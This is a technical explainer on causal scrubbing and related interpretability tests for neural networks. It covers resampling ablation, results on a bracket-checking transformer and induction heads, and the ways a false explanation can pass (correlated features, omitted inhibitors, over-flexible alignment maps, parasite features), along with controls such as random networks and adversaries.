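The tester first chooses a behaviour to explain, usually a low average loss on some dataset, and writes the claim in three parts. The model graph, $G$, is the network drawn as a set of connected computations, ending in the loss. The interpretation graph, $I$, is the proposed explanation drawn the same way, with each node computing a readable feature. The correspondence, $c$, matches each node of $I$ with a different node of $G$, and every connection in $I$ must also exist in $G$. The correspondence states which activation represents which feature, but not how. Leaving a part of $G$ unmatched means claiming that it doesn't matter for this behaviour.

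The algorithm then works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input from the dataset and keep its label for computing the loss.
2. For each matched node that feeds into the current one, draw a new input on which that node's feature has the same value as on the current input.
3. Move to that node, treat the new input as the current one, and repeat until the model's own inputs are reached.
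4. For all the unmatched nodes that feed into the current one, draw a single input at random, with no restriction, and use their activations on it.
5. Run the model on this mixture and record the loss.

The average over many reference inputs should equal the model's ordinary average loss if the claim is right.

The published example is a model that takes three numbers. Parts A, B and C each receive all three, and a final part combines their results into a prediction. The claim is that A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is above 3, and the final part computes OR, so its output is true if at least one of the two numbers is above 3. Under this claim, C and the third number don't matter. The table traces one pass through the algorithm. The first two inputs come from the original example, and the others are made up.

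| Part of the model | What the new input must have in common with the current one | Input drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | (reference input) | 5, 6, 7, with the label True |
| Final part | At least one of the first two numbers is above 3 | 8, 0, 4 |
| A | The first number is above 3 | 6, 2, 9 |
| B | The second number is not above 3 | 9, 1, 2 |
| A's second and third numbers | Nothing | 1, 3, 5 |
| B's first and third numbers | Nothing | 2, 7, 0 |
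| C | Nothing | 3, 5, 8 |

A therefore runs on 6, 3, 5, B on 2, 1, 0, and C on 3, 5, 8. The only part of the reference input still in use is its label. Both checks were true for the reference input, but now only A's is. The claim permits this because OR gives the same answer in both cases. If the real model were more confident when both numbers are above 3, the swap would change its loss and count against the claim.

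Suppose A actually checks whether the first number is above 5. The claim puts the digits 4 to 9 in one group, so a swap replaces an 8 with a 4 or a 5 a third of the time. A then outputs false, and if B does too, the model gives the wrong answer. The swaps show that the claimed threshold is wrong without anyone having to write code for A or look at its activations.

Two details of the sampling affect what the score means. Each path through the model gets its own copy of the input, so a part that feeds two later parts can run on a different input for each. Unmatched nodes that feed the same node share one random input. Otherwise, the result would depend on whether the tester drew an attention layer as one node or as one node per head.

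Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, prove that the swaps are as random as the claim allows. More precisely, each node of $I$ receives its usual combinations of feature values, with their usual frequencies, and everything else is independent. The main step is short. If the algorithm draws $x'$ from the group that contains the current input, then

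$$P(x') = P(\text{group of } x') \times P(x' \mid \text{group of } x')$$

which is the ordinary probability of drawing $x'$ from the dataset. Repeated swapping therefore doesn't drift towards unusual inputs, although the mixture that reaches a later part may still be one that never occurs naturally. The price of giving every path its own input is computing time, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the size of the explanation.

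### The case for resampling

The random inputs in step 4 amount to resampling, which *Causal scrubbing* defends over zero and mean ablation. The paper argues that it is more useful to say a module doesn't matter when later layers don't depend on which input produced its activations, though they may still rely on the activations having their usual range and variety. A stricter definition, that the network never reads the activations, would almost never hold, because it implies that replacing them with enormous numbers would be harmless. Resampling keeps the range and variety and removes only the connection to the input.

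Zero and mean ablation also change things that the claim doesn't cover. Suppose a network that predicts quantities gives larger answers when a module outputs exactly its mean, which never happens on real inputs. Mean ablation would seem to harm the network on data where its predictions are too high and help it where they are too low, even if the module is irrelevant to both. Or suppose a network trained with dropout has a backup module that takes over whenever the main one outputs zero. Zeroing the main module would switch on the backup and make the main one look unnecessary, while resampling would leave the backup off and reveal that the network depends on the main module.

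Li and Janson objected that resampling also inserts misleading information. This matters less for deciding whether a claim is exactly right, because the misleading information should have no effect if the claim is correct. But it matters a great deal for interpreting a score such as 72%, as the first large application of the method shows.

### Results on a bracket checker

Chan and colleagues studied a three-layer transformer, with two attention heads per layer, that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. It had a loss of 0.0003 nats and an accuracy of 99.99% on the random strings they used for testing.

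A balanced string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. In addition, counting from the right, the opening brackets never outnumber the closing ones. The string "())(" meets the first condition but fails the second at its last bracket. According to the proposed explanation, heads 1.0 and 2.0 check the first condition and head 2.1 checks the second. (The digit before the point is the layer, counting from zero.)

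| Explanation | Loss (nats) | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 compare the totals, head 2.1 checks the running count | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The same, but 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the first bracket is an opening one | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The 93% version, plus how 1.0 and 2.0 get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| The 93% version, plus how 2.1 gets its information | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
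| The 93% version, plus both | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Labels shuffled | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

Splitting a group of inputs that the first version treated as equivalent raised the result from 88% to 93%. For heads 1.0 and 2.0, that version had grouped ")(()" with balanced strings because it has as many opening as closing brackets. But these heads signal that a string is unbalanced when it starts with a closing bracket. Excluding such swaps reduced the loss on balanced strings from 1.31 to 0.65 nats. Chan and colleagues admit that they couldn't have told from the original 88% alone that anything was missing.

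The next two versions add detail. In one, head 0.0 writes the overall proportion of opening brackets along a particular direction of the residual stream at the first bracket's position, and heads 1.0 and 2.0 use this value. In the other, head 2.1 combines a separate check at every position. Chan and colleagues at first assumed that each check used the proportion of opening brackets from that position to the end of the string, but this version recovered only 77%. Using a weighted average of the proportions on either side of the position raised this to 84%. Both quantities give the same verdict on whether a string is balanced, so comparing the model's answers with the explanation's could not have distinguished them.

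The scores fall as the explanations become more specific because each added detail permits more swaps. The most detailed version combines activations from up to 51 inputs in one run: four each for heads 1.0 and 2.0, 42 for head 2.1, and one for everything else. Its score of 72% therefore doesn't by itself make it a worse explanation than a version that scores 93% but leaves most of the mechanism unexplained.

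But 72% is also less impressive than it sounds. The 0% mark is the loss after shuffling the labels, which is high because the model is very confident and shuffling makes it wrong on 39% of strings. That error rate implies that about 26% of the strings are balanced, so a model that always gave a 26% chance of balance would have a loss of only 0.57 nats. Against that baseline, the two lowest scores would be negative, and both of the 88% scores would be barely above zero. Chan and colleagues knew that shuffling the labels sets a more lenient baseline than an uninformed but well-calibrated guess, but they chose it because they wanted to explain why the model makes its particular guesses. The swapped model for the most detailed explanation still classifies 82% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced", so the explanation captures something real. The swapped model's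 errors add a lot to its loss because it remains confident when it is wrong.

### Results on induction heads

The tests on induction heads used the two-layer model whose head 0.0 mostly attends to the previous token. Resampling the outputs of the model's two induction heads raised the loss on the selected tokens from 0.160 to 0.213 nats. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports how much of that 0.053-nat increase each explanation recovers.

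In the simple account, an induction head's queries and values come directly from the current token's embedding, and its keys come from the previous-token head. The table shows the results of testing each part alone, and then all three together.

| Explanation | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| First-layer heads contribute through their typical attention to the current or previous token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
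| Queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads left intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Three of those heads treated as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The first revision took into account that many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token and so transform its representation predictably. The second let the induction heads match a run of up to three tokens, which makes sense because a longer match is better evidence of repetition.

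The last two revisions concern heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which often attend to every earlier copy of the current token. For example, on the last "Democratic" in a passage, head 0.2 attended to every occurrence of the word. Taking its attention weights from an unrelated text destroys this pattern. Leaving these three heads and the previous-token head unchanged recovered 91%, but left their behaviour unexplained. The researchers then noticed that attending to another copy of a token in the first layer gives the same result as attending to the token itself, since both copies have the same code there. They replaced the three heads' patterns with attention to the current token only, took the remaining error from another text, and recovered 86%. They preferred this explanation to the one at 91% because it makes stronger claims about what the heads do.

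In every row, the combined score is close to the product of the separate scores. For the simple account, the product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90, or 36%, and the measured score is 35%. An explanation with three parts that each recover 90% might therefore recover only about 73% as a whole, which is a good reason to make all the swaps at once. The simple account's low score was not a great surprise to specialists. Some of the people who had proposed the account made guesses in roughly the right range when the researchers described the experiment to them.

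These explanations are also less complete than those for the bracket checker. They specify which paths carry the relevant information, but every node in the interpretation passes its input along unchanged, so the tests don't check what the induction heads compute from that information.

### Grouping and function

Causal scrubbing checks only how a claim groups inputs. Suppose a module counts the opening brackets in a text, and call the count $n$. The claim that the module computes $n$ and the claim that it computes $n + 1$ permit the same swaps and get the same score, because any two inputs with the same $n$ also have the same $n + 1$. The same is true of a claim that the module computes $n^2$, or any other function that gives each count a different value.

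Interchange interventions with different counts also don't show whether the module stores $n$ or $n + 1$. A high-level program that stores $n + 1$ and subtracts 1 before using it makes all the same predictions as one that stores $n$. In one sense, the two claims then differ only in what they call the module's states. They become different claims once they specify the number the module passes on.

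Inserting a written function can distinguish a claim of $n$ from a claim of $n + 1$. If later layers normally receive 3 and the substitute supplies 4, the output will change. But fitting a constant to recorded activations hides the difference, because it turns $n + 1$ back into $n$. Resampling the remainder also hides it, because the remainder is −1 on every input, so one borrowed from another text corrects the error exactly. Only a test that drops the remainder and fits no constant separates the two claims. A claim of $n^2$ is easier to catch. If $n$ takes the values 0 to 3 equally often, the best multiplier and constant for $n^2$ produce about 0.43, 0.73, 1.65 and 3.18 instead of 0, 1, 2 and 3.

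In their test of the bracket checker, Chan and colleagues included one written function, which predicts the activation of head 0.0 from the proportion of opening brackets. They replaced the activation with this prediction plus the prediction error from an unrelated string, and the score stayed at 88%. This supports their account of how the activation changes with the proportion, which the swaps alone could not have tested, but it does not test whether the constant part of the function is right.

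*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* examines the same limitation with small programs whose workings are known. One program decides whether $1/x_0$ is less than $1/x_1$ for digits from 1 to 9. A claim that it decides whether $x_0$ is greater than $x_1$ omits the reciprocals but still gets a perfect score, because the two comparisons always give the same answer.

The method does detect a wrong order of steps if the claim includes the intermediate results. Another program adds four digits as $((x_0 + x_1) + x_2) + x_3$. The researchers tested all 24 possible orders as explanations. Exchanging $x_0$ and $x_1$ did not increase the error, because their sum is the same either way. Other changes did, and the error grew with the number of incorrect intermediate sums in the explanation. For example, if the first step in the explanation adds $x_2$ and $x_3$, the swaps preserve that sum but let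 $x_0 + x_1$ change, which changes the final answer. For the same reason, the method can distinguish two sorting algorithms that always return the same list, provided the explanation breaks the algorithm into steps.

A claim can also divide the inputs too finely without lowering its score. If A checks only whether the first number is above 3, a claim that A encodes the exact number permits swaps only between inputs with the same first number, and these swaps don't change A's result. At the extreme, a claim that every part of the network encodes the whole input permits no real swaps and recovers 100%. A high score therefore has to be interpreted alongside how much swapping the claim allowed. The test can also miss errors in coarser claims when features nearly always occur together.

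### Exact matches and missing matches

The permitted swaps require exactly equal feature values, which suits yes-or-no features but not continuous ones. If a module encodes the average sentiment of a text, a text with a value of 0.731 can't exchange activations with one at 0.732, even though the difference should hardly matter. *Causal scrubbing* points out that this is inconsistent with accepting explanations that recover well under 100% of the loss. It also describes experiments with a version that makes some swaps more likely than others, but that version raises unsolved problems, such as how to combine two explanations into one.

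A second difficulty is that the dataset may contain no other input with the required features. Their example is a text with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular last name at positions 13, 46 and 234. Web text probably contains only one such sequence, so the test can't check a claim that treats all such sequences as equivalent.

Having too few matching inputs also inflates the score. The algorithm can draw the current input again, and it always does if no other input matches. The activation then stays the same, so the swap appears harmless. If the current input and one other are equally likely to be drawn, half of the swaps do nothing, so swapping a single module appears to do only half the damage it would if the algorithm always drew the other input. A tester can guard against this by reporting how many inputs each group contains or by excluding the original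 input from the draw. Better still, the tester can write more matching inputs, such as new sentences with the same names in the same places.

### The authors' later assessments

In a comment on *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, one of the method's developers regretted having presented it as a test of explanations. The developer wrote that they should have said it computes one especially strong prediction of an explanation, which researchers can then compare with the truth. An explanation can still be wrong when that prediction is correct, although an incorrect prediction counts against it.

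A few months after *Causal scrubbing* was published, Buck Shlegeris, one of its original authors, wrote in the comments that it had been a substantial mistake to assume that the meaning of a percentage of loss recovered was clear. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically right, but the team was getting lower scores, which did not show whether an explanation was good enough to use or so incomplete as to be worthless.

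In a later, harsher verdict in the same comments, Shlegeris still considered the score by far the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers, but thought the work's main contribution was negative. The work had shown that induction heads are not the simple circuit many people had described, and it gave mediocre results for the circuit that chooses between two names in GPT-2. Variengien, who had helped find that circuit, ran the test by resampling only the attention heads outside the circuit. The feed-forward layers were left intact because the original study had not examined them.

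According to Shlegeris, few researchers adopted the method because it is a nuisance to implement and shows that their explanations are bad. Shlegeris wrote that no one had yet produced a very faithful explanation of anything in a model larger than a toy, and that the results helped persuade the Redwood team to give up this line of research within months. Shlegeris now recommends judging methods that use a model's internals by whether they help with a practical task.

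A commenter replied to this review with examples of explanations that had done better. The commenter had written a separate version of causal scrubbing and applied it to small networks trained on modular arithmetic, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. The published explanation, in which the network represents numbers by waves of a few key frequencies, held up quite well. Other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to two interpretability puzzles. The commenter gave no scores, and all the examples were toy models, so the reply doesn't contradict Shlegeris's claim about larger ones. But it shows that the method can support an explanation when the network's algorithm is simple enough to write down.

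## How a false claim can pass

A swap can leave a network's outputs almost unchanged even when the claim about what the module computes is false. If removing the module would barely change the outputs, as with many attention heads, any substitute will pass the test. Ablation exposes that case, but false claims can also pass for modules that strongly affect the outputs.

### Features that occur together

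A detector of A passes as a detector of B if the test data never contain one without the other. The two-bit model had this problem on a dataset of only 00 and 11, where copying a bit and computing AND give the same output.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a philosophical paper on what it takes for a system to run an algorithm, discusses an example from child psychology. A child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching items or neither does. If the child succeeds, an internal state that records whether the last two items are the same could explain every answer, but so could one that registers only matching facial expressions, because the last two items are always faces. Replacing the faces with arrows that point up or down distinguishes the two explanations, because a child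 with a general notion of sameness should still succeed.

The clearest sign of this problem is a rival claim that scores about as well when the tester swaps it in. Collecting more natural text may not distinguish the two claims. If they disagree on a fraction $q$ of inputs, a sample of $n$ inputs contains no disagreement with probability $(1-q)^n$, so the tester needs about $3/q$ inputs for a 95% chance of seeing one. For features that differ on one text in 10,000, that is about 30,000 texts.

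Writing the missing inputs is more efficient. The tester prepares four equal-sized groups, with A only, B only, both and neither, and reports a score for each. If the module detects A, a substitute that detects B will give the wrong value on half of these inputs.

### Good scores from the wrong outputs

A false claim can also pass because the tester measures the wrong thing. In the comments on *Causal scrubbing*, one reader imagined a network that computes $\sin x$ and a test set on which the correct answer is always 0. A swapped model that computed $\cos x$ would have the same average squared error, because $\sin^2 x$ and $\cos^2 x$ both average one half over a full cycle. It would recover 100% of the loss while giving different answers on nearly every input. Comparing the two models' outputs on each input would catch this.

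A claim can do even better if it mentions the correct answer. *Causal scrubbing* describes a model that receives a number and a setting, easy or hard, and must guess the last bit of the number's hash, a scrambled version of the number that the model can't compute. A right guess scores 2 points on easy inputs and 10 on hard ones, a wrong guess loses 1 on easy inputs and 20 on hard ones, and "I don't know" scores 0. The model therefore guesses on easy inputs, averaging 0.5 points, and says "I don't know" on hard ones, which gives it an overall average of 0.25.

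Suppose someone claims that the model outputs its guess on easy inputs and the correct answer on hard ones. Under this claim, if the correct answer to a hard input is 1, the test may swap in any easy input on which the model guesses 1. Half of the swaps for hard inputs bring in such a guess, and each earns 10 points because the guess matches the correct answer. The average on hard inputs rises from 0 to 5. On easy inputs it falls to 0.25, since half of those swaps bring in an "I don't know". Overall, the swapped model scores 2.625, more than ten times as much as the original.

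A tester should be suspicious when the swapped model beats the original. Comparing outputs exposes the false claim here, because the swapped model answers half of the hard questions and the original answers none.

### Omitted inhibitors

Comparing outputs doesn't catch everything, as a reply to the comment about $\cos x$ pointed out. The reply described a network whose output is the sum of three parts:

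$$f(x) = \sin x + \sin x - \sin x$$

Of the three parts, A and B produce the behaviour, and C, an inhibitor, works against it. An account that mentions only A still predicts every output exactly. Whether a test detects the omission of B and C depends on what the tester does to them. In the table, $x'$ and $x''$ are other inputs drawn at random.

| Treatment of B and C | Output |
|---|---|
| Remove both | $\sin x$ |
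| Take both from one other input | $\sin x$ |
| Take them from separate inputs | $\sin x + \sin x' - \sin x''$ |
| Remove only B | $0$ |
| Remove only C | $2\sin x$ |

The incomplete account passes with a perfect score under the first two treatments. Ablating B or C alone has a large effect, which is a sign that the account is missing something, so the tester should ablate the omitted parts one at a time as well as together.

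Inhibitors rarely cancel another part exactly, but partial cancellation can still hide a gap. Suppose one part of a model raises the correct word's lead by 4 logits, a second raises it by 2, and an inhibitor lowers it by 1, for a total lead of 5. An account that covers only the first part gives a lead of 4, or 80% of the total. It seems to miss only 1 logit, but it omits one effect of +2 and another of −1. Someone explaining how GPT-2 predicts a word could make this mistake by leaving out its copy-suppressing head, L10H7.

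### Errors drawn separately

Separate draws exposed the incomplete account because B and C normally cancel, and drawing them from different inputs stops the cancellation. When two errors normally reinforce each other, separate draws instead make a claim look better than it is.

Suppose a claim dismisses two error terms, $e_1$ and $e_2$, as noise. Write $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ for their standard deviations and $\rho$ for the correlation between them. If the tester takes both from the same random input, the variance of their sum is what it was in the original network:

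$$\operatorname{Var}(e_1 + e_2) = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

If two errors have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $\rho$, their sum has variance $\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$. If the tester draws the errors independently from separate inputs, the last term disappears, so the variance falls by $2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$ when $\rho$ is positive. When the loss is squared error and the errors are unrelated to the correct answer, the loss falls by the same amount.

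The effect is easiest to see when a tester takes one error $e$, with variance $\sigma^2$, and writes it as $e/2 + e/2$. The halves correlate perfectly, so a shared draw gives the full variance of $\sigma^2$. Separate draws give

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{4} + \frac{\sigma^2}{4} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2}$$

With $k$ equal pieces the variance would be $\sigma^2/k$, even though the network is the same and the tester has only drawn it with more nodes. If $\sigma^2$ is 1, splitting the error in two lowers the variance to 0.5. The claim could then omit a useful signal that reduces the loss by 0.5 and still recover 100% of the loss.

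To check for this, the tester can run the test with shared draws and then with separate ones. A lower loss under separate draws means the dismissed errors tend to reinforce each other. Comparing outputs rather than losses also reduces the problem, because the mean squared gap between the swapped and original outputs is $2\sigma^2$ with a shared draw and $1.5\sigma^2$ with two halves, so neither version looks like a match. The method's developers still preferred loss, partly to avoid having to explain the network's noise.

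### Fitting with too much freedom

Testers seldom find a program's variable in just a few of a network's neurons, so distributed alignment search trains an invertible map $\phi$ from the network's internal state to new coordinates. The tester makes an interchange intervention on some of those coordinates and converts the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. Training adjusts $\phi$ to make the network's answers after these swaps match the program's predictions.

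Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, this search can match any network to any algorithm. The proof makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different internal states at every layer.
3. At every layer, some internal state leads to each possible output.
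4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
5. The network gives the correct answers on ordinary inputs.

Roughly, the second assumption lets the map identify which inputs went into a swap, and the third guarantees that some state will produce whatever answer the algorithm predicts. The map can then work like an enormous lookup table. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost always satisfy the second assumption, if one ignores rounding.

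The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it. To test whether training can, Sutter and colleagues used sentences like the one about Mary and John. The proposed algorithm stores whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, then uses this to choose the recipient. With a flexible map, interchange accuracy reached 100% for Pythia language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect interchange accuracy from the start. With linear maps, interchange accuracy followed the model's ability to do the task much more closely.

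An equality task like the child's gave similar results. With linear maps, accuracy dropped in the third layer of a small trained network, which suggested that the relevant information was easier to find in earlier layers. With a flexible map, the difference between layers disappeared. Flexible maps also exceeded 80% accuracy on random networks, where guessing between the two answers would give about 50%. However, one of the three algorithms stayed near 50% with every map, probably because even the flexible maps were too small.

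The maps also had low accuracy on test sentences that shared no names with the training sentences. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme case of overfitting, and suggest that an alignment should work beyond its training data before anyone treats it as an explanation.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts the theorem but draws a milder conclusion. On its account, if a map gives control over a network, the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. That doesn't make the algorithm a good explanation, because people usually want to know what a network will do on new inputs or after more training, and a lookup table for old inputs is little help with either. This seems a reasonable way to keep the definition, but the evidence for an explanation must then come from tests on new data rather than from the accuracy score.

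For replacement tests, the danger is greatest when researchers train a substitute $g_\theta$ on the model's final output:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,D(g_\theta(u(x)),\,x)\big)\big]$$

The theorem doesn't cover this case directly, but there is similar freedom here because many different values in the module's place lead to the same prediction, and any of them satisfies the training objective. A large substitute could even learn to predict the model's final answer from $u(x)$ and write it into the residual stream, performing the later layers' computation as well as the module's. A close match on final outputs therefore shows that training succeeded, but is weak evidence about what the module computes.

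A tester can check such a substitute with a measure not used in training, such as how closely its output matches the module's own. The tester can also replace only some of the layers, as Hu and colleagues did when they found transcoders that worked well only when used together. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, also found that transcoders overfitted to their training objectives, so good performance on one measure did not fully carry over to others.

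### Linear maps can fail too

Restricting $\phi$ to linear functions rules out the lookup table but not every false alignment. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) begin with an imaginary language model that makes verbs agree with singular and plural subjects. They add one neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. They connect it to nothing, so it can't affect any output.

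Suppose the tester swaps activity along a diagonal, halfway between this neuron's gender direction and a direction that makes the next verb plural. "The man" and "the woman" have the same value along the verb direction but differ by 2 along the gender direction, so their diagonal coordinates differ by $\sqrt{2}$. Copying the diagonal coordinate from "the woman" into "the man" adds 1 along each of the original directions. If that is enough to make the verb plural, the experiment appears to show that the model uses gender to choose between "is" and "are".

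The researchers call this a parasite feature, and they also found it in real models. Using rotations followed by a linear adjustment of only two coordinates, they could make Pythia-1B appear to choose the verb's number by the subject's gender. Rotations alone had some effect but worked less consistently. The researchers prove that rotations alone can also produce parasite features, but under stricter conditions.

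The gender claim is implausible, but researchers had taken the second example seriously. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly, and a published benchmark suggests that it might store whether to carry a 1. Swapping a two-dimensional part of layer 20, located using the maps, changed the answer by 10, just as swapping a stored carry would. Yet removing that part lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with about 99.1% after removing random parts of the same size. The carry information could also be linked to changes other than 10, which a true carry variable would not explain.

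A map of the model's output across the two dimensions shows another sign. Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved the internal state to points all over this plane and recorded the output at each. In the parasitic cases, the direction that separated the two kinds of input was at right angles to the direction that changed the output. By contrast, for ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. A tester can make this plot for any pair of dimensions. Ablation is also a useful check, but a small drop in accuracy isn't conclusive, because other parts of a model may compensate for the loss.

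### More than one right answer

Many explanations can fit even a very small network equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true.

The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still gave every correct answer with the rest removed, and found 85. They then assigned a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron in a circuit, and required the gates to agree with the neurons' activations. Each circuit had an average of about 536 valid assignments, giving 45,543 explanations in total.

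They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for its variables in the network. They tried only two algorithms but found 159 ways to match them to groups of neurons with 100% interchange accuracy, including matches for both algorithms.

As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and groups of neurons, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

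These counts probably overstate the problem for a careful replacement test. XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, so many different gates agree on all of them. A circuit also counted as perfect if it gave the right answers, even if its numerical output differed from the full network's. A replacement test fixes the module's location, which leaves fewer candidates, and comparing output probabilities would reject some of those. But no published result shows that only one would remain.

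Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, since Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity could not narrow the candidates to one. They also question whether a single explanation is necessary. For someone who wants to predict or control a network, any explanation that does so reliably may be enough. But the claim that a module computes AND is stronger, and anyone making it has to consider the other gates that fit the evidence.

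*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two reasons a tester can end up with too many explanations. Many functions may fit the same data, in which case it helps to allow only simple ones. The network may also contain several mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour. Simplicity doesn't help then, and the tester needs more varied interventions to tell the mechanisms apart.

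### Rival functions and random networks

A substitute's score is more informative when compared with the score of a substitute based on a wrong claim that had an equal chance to fit. Both substitutes should have the same inputs, number of fitted parameters and amount of training data. A constant output is too easy to beat, as is a random program that attends to implausible positions.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three rivals of this kind for sparse autoencoders. They trained one version with the vectors that the units write fixed at random values, and another with the weights that decide when each unit is active fixed at random values. In the third, the written vectors could move only a short way from their random starting points.

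The partly frozen autoencoders did nearly as well as fully trained ones. They scored 0.79 against 0.85 for explained variance, 0.87 against 0.90 on an automated test of how interpretable their units were, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test that used units to edit a model's output. High scores on these measures are therefore poor evidence that training found the features the model uses. A tester could apply the same control to a transcoder by freezing half of it at random, training the other half, and swapping it into the model.

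Another control applies the same method to a different network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. The reconstruction and interpretability scores were, in many settings, similar to those for trained models.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends such controls generally. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain responses because they hadn't corrected for the number of comparisons. With $B$ randomised networks, of which $k$ score at least as well as the real one, a standard test gives

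$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

so 20 networks are enough to get below 0.05. Cheaper variants randomise only one block of layers, rotate the residual stream at random or shuffle the labels.

In a replacement test, the tester should repeat the whole procedure on each random network, including the search for a candidate. Effect explained is a better measure than loss recovered, because ablation barely changes the loss of a network that has learned nothing. If a random network gets the same score, the original result reflects the procedure or the architecture more than what the network has learned.

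### New inputs

The failure on unfamiliar names shows why the final test needs a different kind of data from that used for fitting. A random split of one dataset would have put the same names in both the fitting and test sets. The tester should hold out something that should not matter if the claim is true, such as particular names, topics or sentence structures, and then test the substitute on it without further changes.

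Stability on new wording isn't enough by itself. Ladner and Althoff imagine a substitute whose active units are the same for every input, so its interpretation would stay the same under every paraphrase but be useless. They therefore also rely on a limit they proved on how far the substitute's output can differ from the original's. Retraining a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 lowered that limit by about 90%, but they could guarantee only that two or three of its 20 most active units would stay among the top 20. A fair test also has to check whether the original model's behaviour changed.

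### Adversaries

The controls described so far depend on the tester thinking of the right alternative. *Causal scrubbing* suggests giving that job to an adversary, who may add detail to the claim but not remove any. A swap is then allowed only if both the original claim and the adversary's addition permit it. If the score changes a lot, the original claim left out something important.

This works on each of the earlier examples. In the guessing game, the adversary adds that the setting matters, so hard inputs can exchange places only with other hard inputs. The model goes back to saying "I don't know", and the score falls from 2.625 to the true 0.25. For the split error, the adversary requires both halves to come from the same input, which restores the full variance. For the network with an inhibitor, the adversary keeps C's real value. The output becomes

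$$\sin x + \sin x' - \sin x = \sin x'$$

which has nothing to do with the current input.

The proposal has no method for combining two explanations that divide the network in incompatible ways, and the additions might be too complicated for a person to follow. It also suggests that there may be no efficient procedure for rejecting every false explanation. An explanation could therefore be false even if an adversary finds no flaw in it, especially if the search was not thorough.

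Braun and colleagues, at Goodfire, turned a related idea into a training method. They split each weight matrix of a language model into a sum of very simple matrices, or pieces. A second network estimates how important each piece is for the current token, on a scale from 0 to 1. If piece $c$ has importance $g_c$, an adversary may multiply it by any number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1, and looks for the combination that does the most damage:

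$$\max_{g_c \le m_c \le 1} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f_m(x)\big)$$

where $f_m$ is the model with the altered pieces. An unimportant piece can therefore be fully present, absent or anything in between. This is a much stricter test than removing all the unimportant pieces together. In the network with an inhibitor, the adversary would remove B and keep C, and the output would drop to zero.

One study applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces were in use, of which an average of 205 counted as important for each token. Random multipliers raised the loss only from 2.71 to 2.84 nats. An adversary that improved its choice of multipliers over 20 steps produced a KL divergence of 0.83 nats, which rose to 3.84 with 80 steps and 40.2 with 320.

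The random test would have missed nearly all of this. But the large figures don't prove that the decomposition is wrong, and Braun and colleagues say that complete resistance to an adversary may not be desirable. With thousands of multipliers to adjust, an adversary can find combinations that no text would produce, and may switch on hidden pathways. A fair comparison would give the adversary the same number of steps against each rival explanation.

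### Networks with a known mechanism

Even with all these controls, the tester still has to guess at the true mechanism, unless the network was built to contain a known one. Miller and colleagues used such a network, a compiled transformer, to check circuit searches. The tester knows what every head in such a network computes, and so can try the replacement test on claims known to be true or false.

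The false claims should imitate mistakes that people make. For instance, one could name a feature that always accompanies the right one, and another could leave out an inhibitor. The share of false claims that pass estimates the test's error rate, and a good estimate requires many claims. If none of 20 false claims passed, the true share that would pass could still be as high as 14%, the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval.

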